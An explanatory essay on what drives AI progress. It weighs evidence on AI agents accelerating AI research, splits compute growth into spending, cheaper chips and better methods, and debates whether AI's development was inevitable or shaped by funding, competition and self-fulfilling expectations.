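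The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR did not run a controlled experiment, so it had to judge how much of the change came from AI rather than other causes. The estimate also reveals little about the effect of competition, because companies were already competing during the earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025.

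Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, thinks benchmarks are misleading because they favour neat tasks that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with OpenAI's and Google's records of real work. Extending METR's benchmark trend to September 2026 suggests that the best models should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the length in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length in Google's (about 9 minutes).

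Those figures are consistent with OpenAI's 46 percent success rate on much longer tasks, because Naam requires 80 percent success, but they show how unreliable agents still are in ordinary work. The comparison may be unfair to the agents, because researchers sometimes give them tasks that nobody could complete, while a benchmark normally contains only tasks with a known solution. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher a great deal of work if its failures are quick to spot and do little harm.

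### The feedback condition

Better agents speed up the research that produces still better agents. Because improvements usually get harder to find, progress accelerates only if each one raises research output by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next.

Forethought illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose that AI can do all AI research, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that each copy of the AI writes one useful paper a month. After a certain number of papers, researchers learn how to run the AI with half the computing, so the same chips can run twice as many copies. The table compares a case in which each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last with one in which it needs only one and a half times as many:

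| Doubling | Copies at work | Papers needed if difficulty triples | Time taken | Papers needed if difficulty rises by half | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

In both cases the research gets harder and the workforce doubles each time. Progress slows down if the difficulty more than doubles and speeds up if it less than doubles. When progress speeds up, the model predicts an infinite number of doublings within eight months. Physical limits would eventually prevent this, but the model still shows the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress.

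Forethought expresses the condition with a number, r, which is how many times the software doubles in effectiveness each time the total research done so far doubles. With fixed hardware, each doubling of the software then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.7, each takes about 35 percent longer than the last, and if r is 3, each takes about 37 percent less.

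Even a value of r below 1 could bring rapid change for a while. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, the software would become about 30 times as effective in a little under a year.

To estimate r, the essay compares past improvements in software with the growth in research effort. For image recognition, Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Forethought thinks these figures leave out some kinds of improvement, such as new abilities, and suggests a value of about 1 to 4 for AI as a whole.

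A company with enough computing to train a leading model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards as a workforce. Forethought thinks that once AI can do all the research, the efficiency of AI software could double every one or two months instead of about every six, before any further acceleration.

### Limits of compute, time and data

These estimates of r come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. Some of the progress that the calculation attributes to people may have come from this added computing power, which let them try more ideas at larger scales, as graphics cards did for AlexNet's designers. If hardware stopped improving, a million artificial researchers might spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

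Forethought replies that better software lets researchers run experiments with less computing, and that they can often predict the result of a large experiment from several small ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Forethought still lowers its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, each takes about 30 percent less time, so under this estimate progress could either speed up or slow down.

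The largest training runs can also last for months, and a new model can't help with research until its training has finished. Researchers could shorten the runs by using some of each gain in efficiency to save time. If they made training 30 times as efficient, for example, they could finish in a third of the time and still put the equivalent of ten times as much computing into the model. Training time would therefore delay the feedback but not prevent it, as long as efficiency kept improving.

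Data may be harder to replace, because AI research has no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's practice games, which each took little computing power. A training run also produces a score, but a large run takes far more computing power. Faster research also doesn't make people write more text for language models to learn from. Models can produce some of their own training material, which should work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers.

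Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues from current data that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with other technologies, but only if rapidly growing resources and better AI make up for the increasing difficulty. He admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have often underestimated AI. METR's later finding at Anthropic is some evidence against him, since it suggests that AI has already sped up progress. But one speedup, even a doubling, doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

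### Dependence on spending

AI-assisted research is very expensive at present. For a typical researcher, it costs $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's real cost is presumably lower, but chips that run research agents can't serve paying customers at the same time. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing or 40 percent of its staff, according to EconoTimes. Few of them would pay with their own money, but their answers suggest that they find the agents worth a large part of the budget.

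The research would soon stop without funding, because somebody has to pay for electricity, repairs and staff, but it might not need ever-growing budgets. Forethought's model keeps the hardware fixed, and if r stayed above 1, progress could speed up without new chips. Nobody has yet observed this. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, when the use of agents was growing quickly, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the rise was due to agents. OpenAI describes computing power as a limit on progress that may become more important as agents remove other limits.

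A useful test would be for a laboratory to keep its computing fixed for a year while its agents improved. Competition makes such a test unlikely, because each company expects its rivals to keep buying chips. Competition may also lead companies to spend on research agents before customers ask for them. The introduction to Naam's essay quotes a social media post about an interview with Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. According to the post, Brown said the company gave AI's ability to do AI research much higher priority than making models that sell.

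## How much came from money, cheaper chips and better methods

AI companies have improved language models by spending more on computing, getting more computing for each dollar, and finding ways to train a better model with the same amount of computing. Researchers' estimates of how fast spending and computing per dollar have grown are fairly solid, but their estimates of how fast methods have improved are much less certain.

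### Spending and cheaper compute

According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. A dollar has therefore bought about 1.43 times as much compute each year as the year before (5 ÷ 3.5).

Because these two rates multiply, the usual way to compare them is to take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

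share due to spending = ln 3.5 / ln 5 = 1.25 / 1.61 ≈ 78 percent.

Cheaper compute accounts for the other 22 percent. The trend in training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, or four tenfold steps. Higher spending accounts for about 3.1 of those steps, a factor of roughly 1,300, and cheaper compute accounts for 0.9, a factor of roughly 8. A company that never raised its training budget could therefore have used about 8 times as much compute at the end of the period as at the start.

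A separate measurement of chip prices gives a similar result. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI added up the computing performance of the AI chips that companies bought and divided it by what they paid. Performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.49 a year after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66. This measurement covers a shorter period than the training figures, and it uses the chips' maximum speed, which they seldom reach. Using 1.49 instead of 1.43 lowers the share due to spending only to 75 percent.

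The growth rates for compute and cost are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows between 4-fold and 6-fold a year, which would put the share due to spending between 90 percent, at the slower rate, and 70 percent, at the faster one. Older figures give a lower share. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put yearly growth at 4.4-fold for compute and 2.4-fold for cost, which gives a share of 59 percent. But the compute figure covers notable models of all kinds since 2010, while the cost figure covers only the largest ones. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found the same 2.4-fold growth in cost for 41 leading models since 2016. By all these central estimates, spending accounts for more than half of the growth in compute.

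The price of compute also depends on both technical progress and the seller's profit. Performance per dollar hardly rose between 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. At the end of 2025, one of Google's own chips gave Google about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 gave its buyers, partly because Google paid little more than the cost of manufacture. If strong demand lets Nvidia keep its prices high, some of the technical improvement in its chips will not make compute cheaper.

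### More chips, longer training and faster chips

Epoch AI has also split the growth in compute by how companies obtained it. This table covers leading models of all kinds since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Longer training | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6-fold a year. This is somewhat less than Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.2-fold for the same group, because Epoch AI does not have all three figures for every model.

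More chips and longer training both cost money. Cottier and colleagues calculate the price of renting the computers as

cost = price per chip-hour × number of chips × hours.

Training a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days takes 24 million chip-hours, and doubling either number would double the cost. Using chips a company already owns also costs it money, because they lose value as better ones appear and can't do other work during the training. According to the figures in the table, chip-hours grew about 2.6-fold a year. At a constant price per chip-hour, the cost would have grown at the same rate, close to the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues measured.

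Faster chips are a technical advance, but they also cost more. Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as its 2016 P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar has risen about 37-fold. Some of the growth in the table's last row therefore also came from spending.

### How much better methods got

Researchers measure an improvement in method by its *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3.

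In some fields, people can run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test of programs that solve logic problems. Programs from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. So two decades of better methods helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

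Language models are harder to compare, because nobody trained a network of 2012 with the compute of 2023. Ho and colleagues instead collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the scaling law that DeepMind's researchers had published with Chinchilla:

L = A / (N e^(at))^α + B / (D e^(bt))^β.

L is again the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. The new symbols are t, the time in years, and a and b, the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each piece of text more useful. If later models reach the same loss with fewer parameters or less text, the fitted values of a and b are higher.

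The team estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If this trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same years. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58 percent of the combined growth and methods for 42 percent.

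But nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, and that some methods may help large models much more than small ones.

Their formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that companies decide how much data and compute to use after small experiments show them how good their methods are. The quality of the methods and the scale of the training may therefore vary together, in which case the formula can't separate their effects.

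This error could go either way. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes gains from better methods to data. If a company with better methods uses less data because it is already ahead of its rivals, the formula overstates progress in methods.

Whitfill's evidence for the second possibility is the value of β, which measures how much extra text helps. β was about 0.37 in experiments that kept the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The calculation divides by β to get the yearly rate of improvement, so if their β is nine times too small, their rate is nine times too high. Correcting it would mean that the compute needed halved only every six years, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

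### Testing methods one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the estimate by training models. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The parts they replaced included the function that each unit applies to its input and the procedure that adjusts the connection strengths. Most of the replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

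The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network common before 2017. Multiplying the gains from the separate changes would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped. The team then multiplied 7.9 by other researchers' estimates for changes it had not tested: a factor of 3 for better training text, 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens, and 2 for *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The result was about 76, which left a factor of about 290 to explain.

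Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation in methods that help more as compute grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05 with an old method and C^−0.06 with a new one, where C is the compute, and that the two are equally good when C is 1. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs C^1.2, so the gain is

C^1.2 / C = C^0.2.

The gain is about 4 at 1,000 times the starting compute and about 16 at a million times, even though nobody has invented anything in between.

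The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. The team then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, its figure for the compute of a leading model in 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share, in logarithms |
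|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes make up 88 percent of the gain the team could account for, and both help more at larger scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Better data or many small improvements the team did not test could explain the difference, but so could an error in extending the trends.

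That error could be large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the 22,000-fold estimate, notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 figures therefore assume that the trend continues as compute grows more than 100,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that hardly anyone has studied how best to train large LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap.

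The results from small models don't depend on this extrapolation. They are good evidence against the idea that a steady stream of inventions made training thousands of times more efficient at every scale. They also suggest that Whitfill's first-pass correction is too large, since the team measured a gain of 7.9 even in small models, whereas the correction leaves a gain of only 3.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same design, a transformer with a mixture of experts, with more compute every year. Its methods seem to improve by about 63 percent a year when the baseline is LSTMs, but show no improvement when it is ordinary transformers, because they are twice as good every year.

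### Limits of growth accounting

Economists call this kind of calculation *growth accounting*. Combining the rates for spending, cheaper compute and methods gives each a share of the total, but the answer depends heavily on the rate for methods. The essay's best guess is that methods and data together now make training about 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This is faster than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes the later stages of training, in which models learn to reason. The table keeps the growth in spending at 3.5-fold a year and the growth in compute per dollar at 1.43-fold:

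| Assumed yearly gain from methods and data | Spending | Cheaper compute | Methods and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 54% | 15% | 30% |
| 3-fold | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 10-fold | 32% | 9% | 59% |
| 50-fold | 23% | 6% | 71% |

Spending therefore contributed most if methods improve 2-fold or 3-fold a year, while methods and data contributed most if they improve 10-fold a year. Current evidence can't rule out either possibility. Cheaper compute contributed least in every row.

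Even exact growth rates would not determine a single share for each factor, because the factors multiply. Suppose that in one year compute grows 5-fold and methods improve 3-fold, for a combined 15-fold gain. If compute grows first, it raises the total from 1 to 5, and better methods then raise it to 15. Compute gets 4 of the 14 points of growth, or 29 percent. If methods improve first, they raise the total from 1 to 3, and compute then raises it to 15 and gets 86 percent. Logarithms give compute 59 percent in either order, but only by adopting the convention that every doubling is equally important.

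Ho and colleagues also tried *Shapley values*, which average a factor's contribution over all orders in which the factors can be added. By this measure, 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in their models' predictions came from larger models and more text, and 5 to 40 percent came from better methods.

The division is even less clear when a method's value depends on compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses earlier results from Gundlach and colleagues, which show a total gain of 21,400-fold from better methods up to 2025. If developers had never used more than 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the apparent progress in methods came from using them with more compute. One could credit that half to the researchers who invented the transformer or to the companies that bought the chips, since neither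 would have produced it alone.

Money also pays for the search for better methods. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with less than 10 percent going to the final training of the models it released. The rest paid for things like experiments, artificial training text and models it never released. The share for final training was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. With less computing power, researchers would run fewer or smaller experiments, which Epoch AI expects would make new methods harder to find.

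AI companies often buy better data, too. They spend billions of dollars on it, according to the essay, which argues that data accounts for much of what researchers have called progress in methods. Some of the apparent gain also comes from how people count compute. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, and an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. That looks like a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency, but only because the count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

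The rates do not show why companies spent the money. Training costs could have grown 3.5-fold a year because executives trusted a scaling law, expected customers or feared a rival. The effect of a technical discovery can also be counted as spending. For example, OpenAI's leaders wanted thousands more chips once researchers could run one experiment across many chips.

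## Whether AI would have developed this way regardless

Measuring the exact contributions of money, chips and methods would still not show what would have happened if people had wanted different things. If Frank Rosenblatt had never wondered how brains learn, or OpenAI's founders had not been afraid of Google, other people might have built much the same systems a few years later. If so, motives explain who did the work and when, but not why AI exists.

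### The case for a fixed order

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that people have very little control over which technologies they develop. They expect "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone decides, because physics limits what is possible and economic incentives push people towards whatever works. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can only delay.

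Barnett and colleagues' evidence is partly that different people often make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. Societies with no contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a civilisation that had developed separately for more than 10,000 years and also had irrigation, currency, street grids and tax officials. The example from AI is GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train such a model became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

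They also discuss technologies that people have held back. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They argue that bans fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

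All three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job in the economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. An engineer with doubts about such work may accept it more easily if they believe it will happen anyway. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The argument also depends partly on motives, because half of the supposed cause is economic incentives, which are people's wishes for profit and advantage. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the fact that most people want to be richer and safer than their rivals matters far more than what any particular person wanted. Their essay therefore supports demand pull about as much as it supports the technical explanation.

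### What lists of discoveries leave out

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched scientists' biographies and notebooks for discoveries that several people had made independently between 1420 and 1901. At least six men claimed to have invented the electric railway. Given railways and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, was the electric railway not inevitable? Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010), which makes the fullest case that technology develops in a fixed order, quotes their question. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Scientists often abandon a project when somebody else publishes first, so many potential multiple discoveries are never recorded. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, 46 percent believed that others had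 anticipated their work once or twice, and 16 percent said more often.

But a list of discoveries can't include inventions that were possible in 1850 and that no one has yet made. Lists can also hide delays. Kelly cites a study of patent disputes in which both sides had a working model within a year of each other in 70 percent of cases. People seldom dispute priority with someone who made the same invention thirty years later, so such disputes will mostly involve inventions made close together.

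The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists, with 1,546 cases in all, and counted how many discoveries had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts followed a *Poisson distribution*, the pattern that rare and independent chance events produce. In this distribution, the probability that exactly k people make a given discovery is

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!,

where μ is the average number of discoverers. Kelly takes the fit as a sign that inventors are interchangeable and inventions inevitable. The formula also predicts how many discoveries nobody makes, however, as these invented cases show:

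| Independent discoverers | Out of 1,000 possible inventions, average of 1 | Out of 1,000, average of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 50 |
| One | 368 | 149 |
| Two | 184 | 224 |
| Three | 61 | 224 |
| Four or more | 19 | 353 |

Suppose 1,000 inventions are possible, and the number of people who independently make each one follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one. A historian would find 632 completed inventions, 264 of them made independently by more than one person, and might well conclude that inventions arise once conditions are right. There would be no record of the 368 that nobody made. The average depends on how many capable people are trying, which depends partly on money and fashion. In this model, paying more researchers to work on an invention brings it closer to being inevitable.

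Prehistory is a better test, because oceans kept people from copying one another. Kelly compared the order in which people on different continents made 53 early inventions. The correlation was 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order) for Africa, western Eurasia and a region covering east Asia and Australia, and 0.85 when he added the Americas. Some of this order is unavoidable, since people must learn to make a blade before they can make an axe. But pottery also came before metalwork every time, for no obvious reason.

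John Troeng, the archaeologist who compiled the list, included only inventions that appeared independently in all three Old World regions. Just 22 of the 53 also appeared in the Americas. The other 31 either were never invented there or left no remains that archaeologists have found. So the comparison is good evidence that societies which make the same inventions make them in a similar order, but much weaker evidence that every society will make them.

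In *Technocalvinism*, Drago gives examples of inventions that people failed to use or lost. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys and built wide paved roads, but had no carts. Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything comparably complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Some historians argue that Mesoamericans had no carts because they lacked suitable animals to pull them, but Drago replies that people can push carts.

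A determinist could answer that carts and complicated gears did arrive in the end. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because any gap, however long, counts as a delay. The exception for technologies without a decisive advantage has the same problem if the only evidence that a technology lacked one is that nobody developed it. To make the theory testable, determinists have to specify beforehand how long a delay it allows. If the limit were a few years, much of the history of AI would contradict the theory, since neural network researchers took up backpropagation twelve years after Paul Werbos's thesis.

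### The compute for GPT-4

The GPT-4 example estimates the delay from Nvidia's revenue, which depends on what customers bought. Nvidia sold so many chips because gamers, cloud companies and AI laboratories wanted them. The estimate therefore assumes that demand and can't show that the compute would have existed without it.

How much compute is enough also depends on the method. Recurrent networks need many times as much as transformers to predict text equally well, so without the transformer the necessary compute would have become available later. A company that could gather enough chips still had to decide to use them to train a single model. The short gap before GPT-4 came when several rich companies were looking to train larger models. Convolutional networks had fewer rich supporters, and about two decades passed before labelled images and cheap chips made them successful with photographs.

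### New data rather than new ideas

Jack Morris makes a different argument that particular inventors hardly mattered. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, he argues that the main ideas behind modern AI existed by the 1990s, and that each big advance since then came when researchers began to use a new kind of data on a large scale:

| Advance | New source of data |
|---|---|
| AlexNet and its successors | ImageNet's labelled photographs |
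| Transformers | Text from the web |
| Training on human feedback | People's judgments of which answers are better |
| Reasoning models | Programs that can check an answer, such as calculators and compilers |

Morris suggests that without AlexNet, some other design would have learned from ImageNet, and that without transformers, researchers might have made do with recurrent networks. He cites a team that spent about a year adjusting a different kind of language model until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. If several designs can learn equally well from the same text, it doesn't matter much who invented which one.

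The ImageNet contest counts against the idea that data alone was enough. Entrants in 2010 and 2011 had the photographs, but error rates barely improved until a team trained a large neural network on graphics chips. Go is an even clearer exception, because AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessors without using any human games. If another design catches up with the transformer after a year of adjustment, that doesn't show that researchers would have persisted with it had the transformer not set the standard.

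Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay from before the transformer, suggested that existing methods and hardware might already be enough for a machine to pass standard exams, given the right examples to learn from. Machines did pass such exams within a few years, and training text was essential, but they used a new design and far more computing power.

Even if Morris is right, motives still matter, because somebody had to produce the data. People would have filled the web with text even if nobody had been interested in AI. But ImageNet existed because Fei-Fei Li ignored her colleagues' advice, and it is much less certain that somebody else would have labelled millions of photographs in the same decade.

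### Competition as the cause of inevitability

Barnett and colleagues treat economic incentives as a constant force, like gravity. The theory of *military–economic adaptationism* is one explanation for this pressure. People are free to ignore a useful technology, but states and companies compete, and those that ignore it may lose a war or their customers. Others then copy the winners. After many rounds of this, technology seems to advance by itself, although people made a choice at every step.

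On this account, scholars who stress human choice and those who stress technology can both be right because they work at different scales. Someone who studies one laboratory for five years will see engineers arguing over designs, while someone who compares the great powers over two centuries will see nearly all of them acquire railways, machine guns and computers.

Competition explains the years after ChatGPT well but the 1970s badly. Google had held back its own conversational model, but it announced a rival chatbot within about two months of ChatGPT's release. In the 1970s, states and companies lost little by neglecting neural networks, because nobody could yet do much with them, so competition gave no one a reason to look for a better way to train them. Rivals copy advantages they can see, so competition does not explain why Geoffrey Hinton worked for decades on a method that seemed to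 have none.

If competition drives AI development, whether AI was inevitable also depends on how intense the competition is. Shifts in power between states change that intensity, and agreements can reduce it. The failed bans in the Mechanize essay show that controlling a valuable technology is hard, but control has sometimes lasted a long time. China kept silk-making from spreading westward for centuries, even though foreigners would have profited greatly from learning it. Governments may also get better at coordinating, and past failures are only limited evidence of what they could then do.

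### Expectations that fulfil themselves

AI companies usually act on what they expect rivals to do before those rivals beat them, and such expectations can keep a technology advancing. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed this idea in *Economic and Sociological Explanation of Technical Change*, which criticises Giovanni Dosi and other economists for treating technological trajectories as natural. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie calls a trajectory a self-fulfilling prophecy, since it continues partly because engineers believe it will.

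MacKenzie's main example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed on how fast these machines would improve, for instance tenfold every five years, or about 58 percent a year. The designer of the ETA 10 told MacKenzie that he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told him to expect chips about four times as fast. The forecast therefore determined the design, because he had to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by making several processors work at once.

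The forecast also limited designers' ambitions. A machine faster than forecast would have been riskier and more expensive, and few customers paid more than $20 million, so designers aimed for the expected speed rather than the highest they could reach.

The best-known forecast of this kind is Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. Mollick (2006) describes how predictions based on the law become production goals, and how meeting those goals then seems to confirm the law. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, people have continually reformulated the law to keep it accurate. Its long success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for either a natural trend or a self-fulfilling prophecy.

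Expectations can even help to bring about something that people oppose. Some critics of accurate nuclear missiles feared the missiles would make a surprise attack more tempting. MacKenzie found that these critics often did not resist, because they assumed no arms control agreement could stop missiles from becoming more accurate. He also found that their silence made it easier to improve the missiles' accuracy.

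MacKenzie accepts that many predictions fail and that the material world limits which ones can come true. It is hard to tell from a successful forecast whether people followed it or could not have changed the outcome. The Technium, Kelly's website, raises this question about a graph of rising speeds that anticipated Sputnik and a Moon landing decades earlier than most enthusiasts expected one. Nobody walked on the Moon for more than fifty years after 1972, although engineers knew how to get there, which suggests that the trend had depended on governments being willing to pay.

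### Belief in inevitable AI

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They trace the belief that AGI must come to writers such as Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1993 Vinge argued that superintelligent machines would bring such an advantage that people would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini think anyone certain that AGI will come has to show that machines can be intelligent, that past trends will continue, and that new ideas will keep overcoming obstacles faster than obstacles accumulate. They cite an estimate that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, which makes the last claim far from obvious.

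The belief matters even if nobody can prove it. Imagine a company that thinks AGI would be dangerous. If it holds back and no rival builds AGI, it helps to avoid a harm worth H. If it holds back and a rival goes ahead, the harm happens anyway and the company also loses its position, worth L. Compared with building AGI itself, holding back is worth

(1 − p) × H − p × L,

where p is the probability that a rival will go ahead. If H is 3 and L is 1, holding back is worth +0.6 when p is 60 percent, but −0.6 when p is 90 percent. The company's view of the danger hasn't changed. It builds AGI only because it has become surer that somebody else will, and if its rivals reason in the same way, they will all be right.

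Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is. Sam Altman's 2015 email to Elon Musk is an example of this belief. Altman thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop people from developing AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. The company he proposed for this purpose, OpenAI, later alarmed Google into moving faster.

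Funding and competition were not enough to produce thinking machines in the 1980s. Japan, Britain and the United States each spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more, fearing that a rival would build them first, but none succeeded because nobody had a method that would work.

### Whether, when and in what form

Asking whether AI was inevitable raises three questions: whether it would have been developed at all, when, and in what form. Barnett and colleagues make their strongest case on the first. AI needed fast computers, a good deal of mathematics and large amounts of digital data, all of which people also wanted for other purposes, such as games, engineering and communication. As computing got cheaper, so did the experiments. By 2012, two gaming cards were enough to transform image recognition. AI would have gone undeveloped only if every curious student with such a card had left the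 problem alone for decades.

Timing depended much more on what people chose to do. Suppose each team working on a problem has a 5 percent chance of solving it each year. The average wait is 1/(0.05 × n) years, where n is the number of teams. If one of two teams gives up, the wait rises from 10 years to 20, but if one of ten gives up, it rises by less than three months. When few people were trying to train networks with several layers, each of them could change the timing by years. Now that so many companies are developing AI, each one has less effect on the pace.

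Money affected timing too. At the 5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, two years multiplied the compute used to train leading language models by 25. With frozen budgets, cheaper chips alone, at 1.43 times as much compute per dollar each year, would have needed

ln 25 / ln 1.43 ≈ 9 years

to provide the same increase. Better methods could have shortened that wait. But without AI companies as customers, chip makers would have had less reason to improve their products, which could have lengthened it.

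Drago names three decisions that he thinks brought AGI decades closer: Google's publication of the transformer, the donations that started OpenAI, and the release of ChatGPT. He overstates the donations, which fell far short of the promised $1 billion. His estimate of decades is also hard to support. He notes that experts now expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2020, but they may have underestimated the technology then. Other companies were also working on ways to process text in parallel, and Google had its own chatbot, so undoing any one of these decisions might have delayed progress by only a year or two. Still, each decision sped up progress, and none was the obvious way to make the most profit.

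People had most influence over the form a technology took. Kelly thinks the general idea of an electric light bulb was inevitable, but he doesn't say that of any particular bulb. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, and their designs varied enormously. During the Second World War, six teams working in secret from one another found the formula for the conditions of a nuclear chain reaction. They wrote it differently and gave it different importance. Only two of the teams used it in their experiments, and one of those two built the bomb.

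Barnett and colleagues predict that forms of AI that replace workers will win out over forms that assist them. They reason that a vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This argument about costs is plausible, but their historical evidence does little to support it. They note that people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt and bamboo in China, so the same general invention took different forms in different places.

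The form an invention takes can matter as much as the invention itself. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller largely agrees that technology shapes societies but points out that a great deal of water stays in lakes and glaciers for a very long time before reaching the ocean. Keller compares AI with the end of British rule. Britain could not have governed its large colonies forever, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes.
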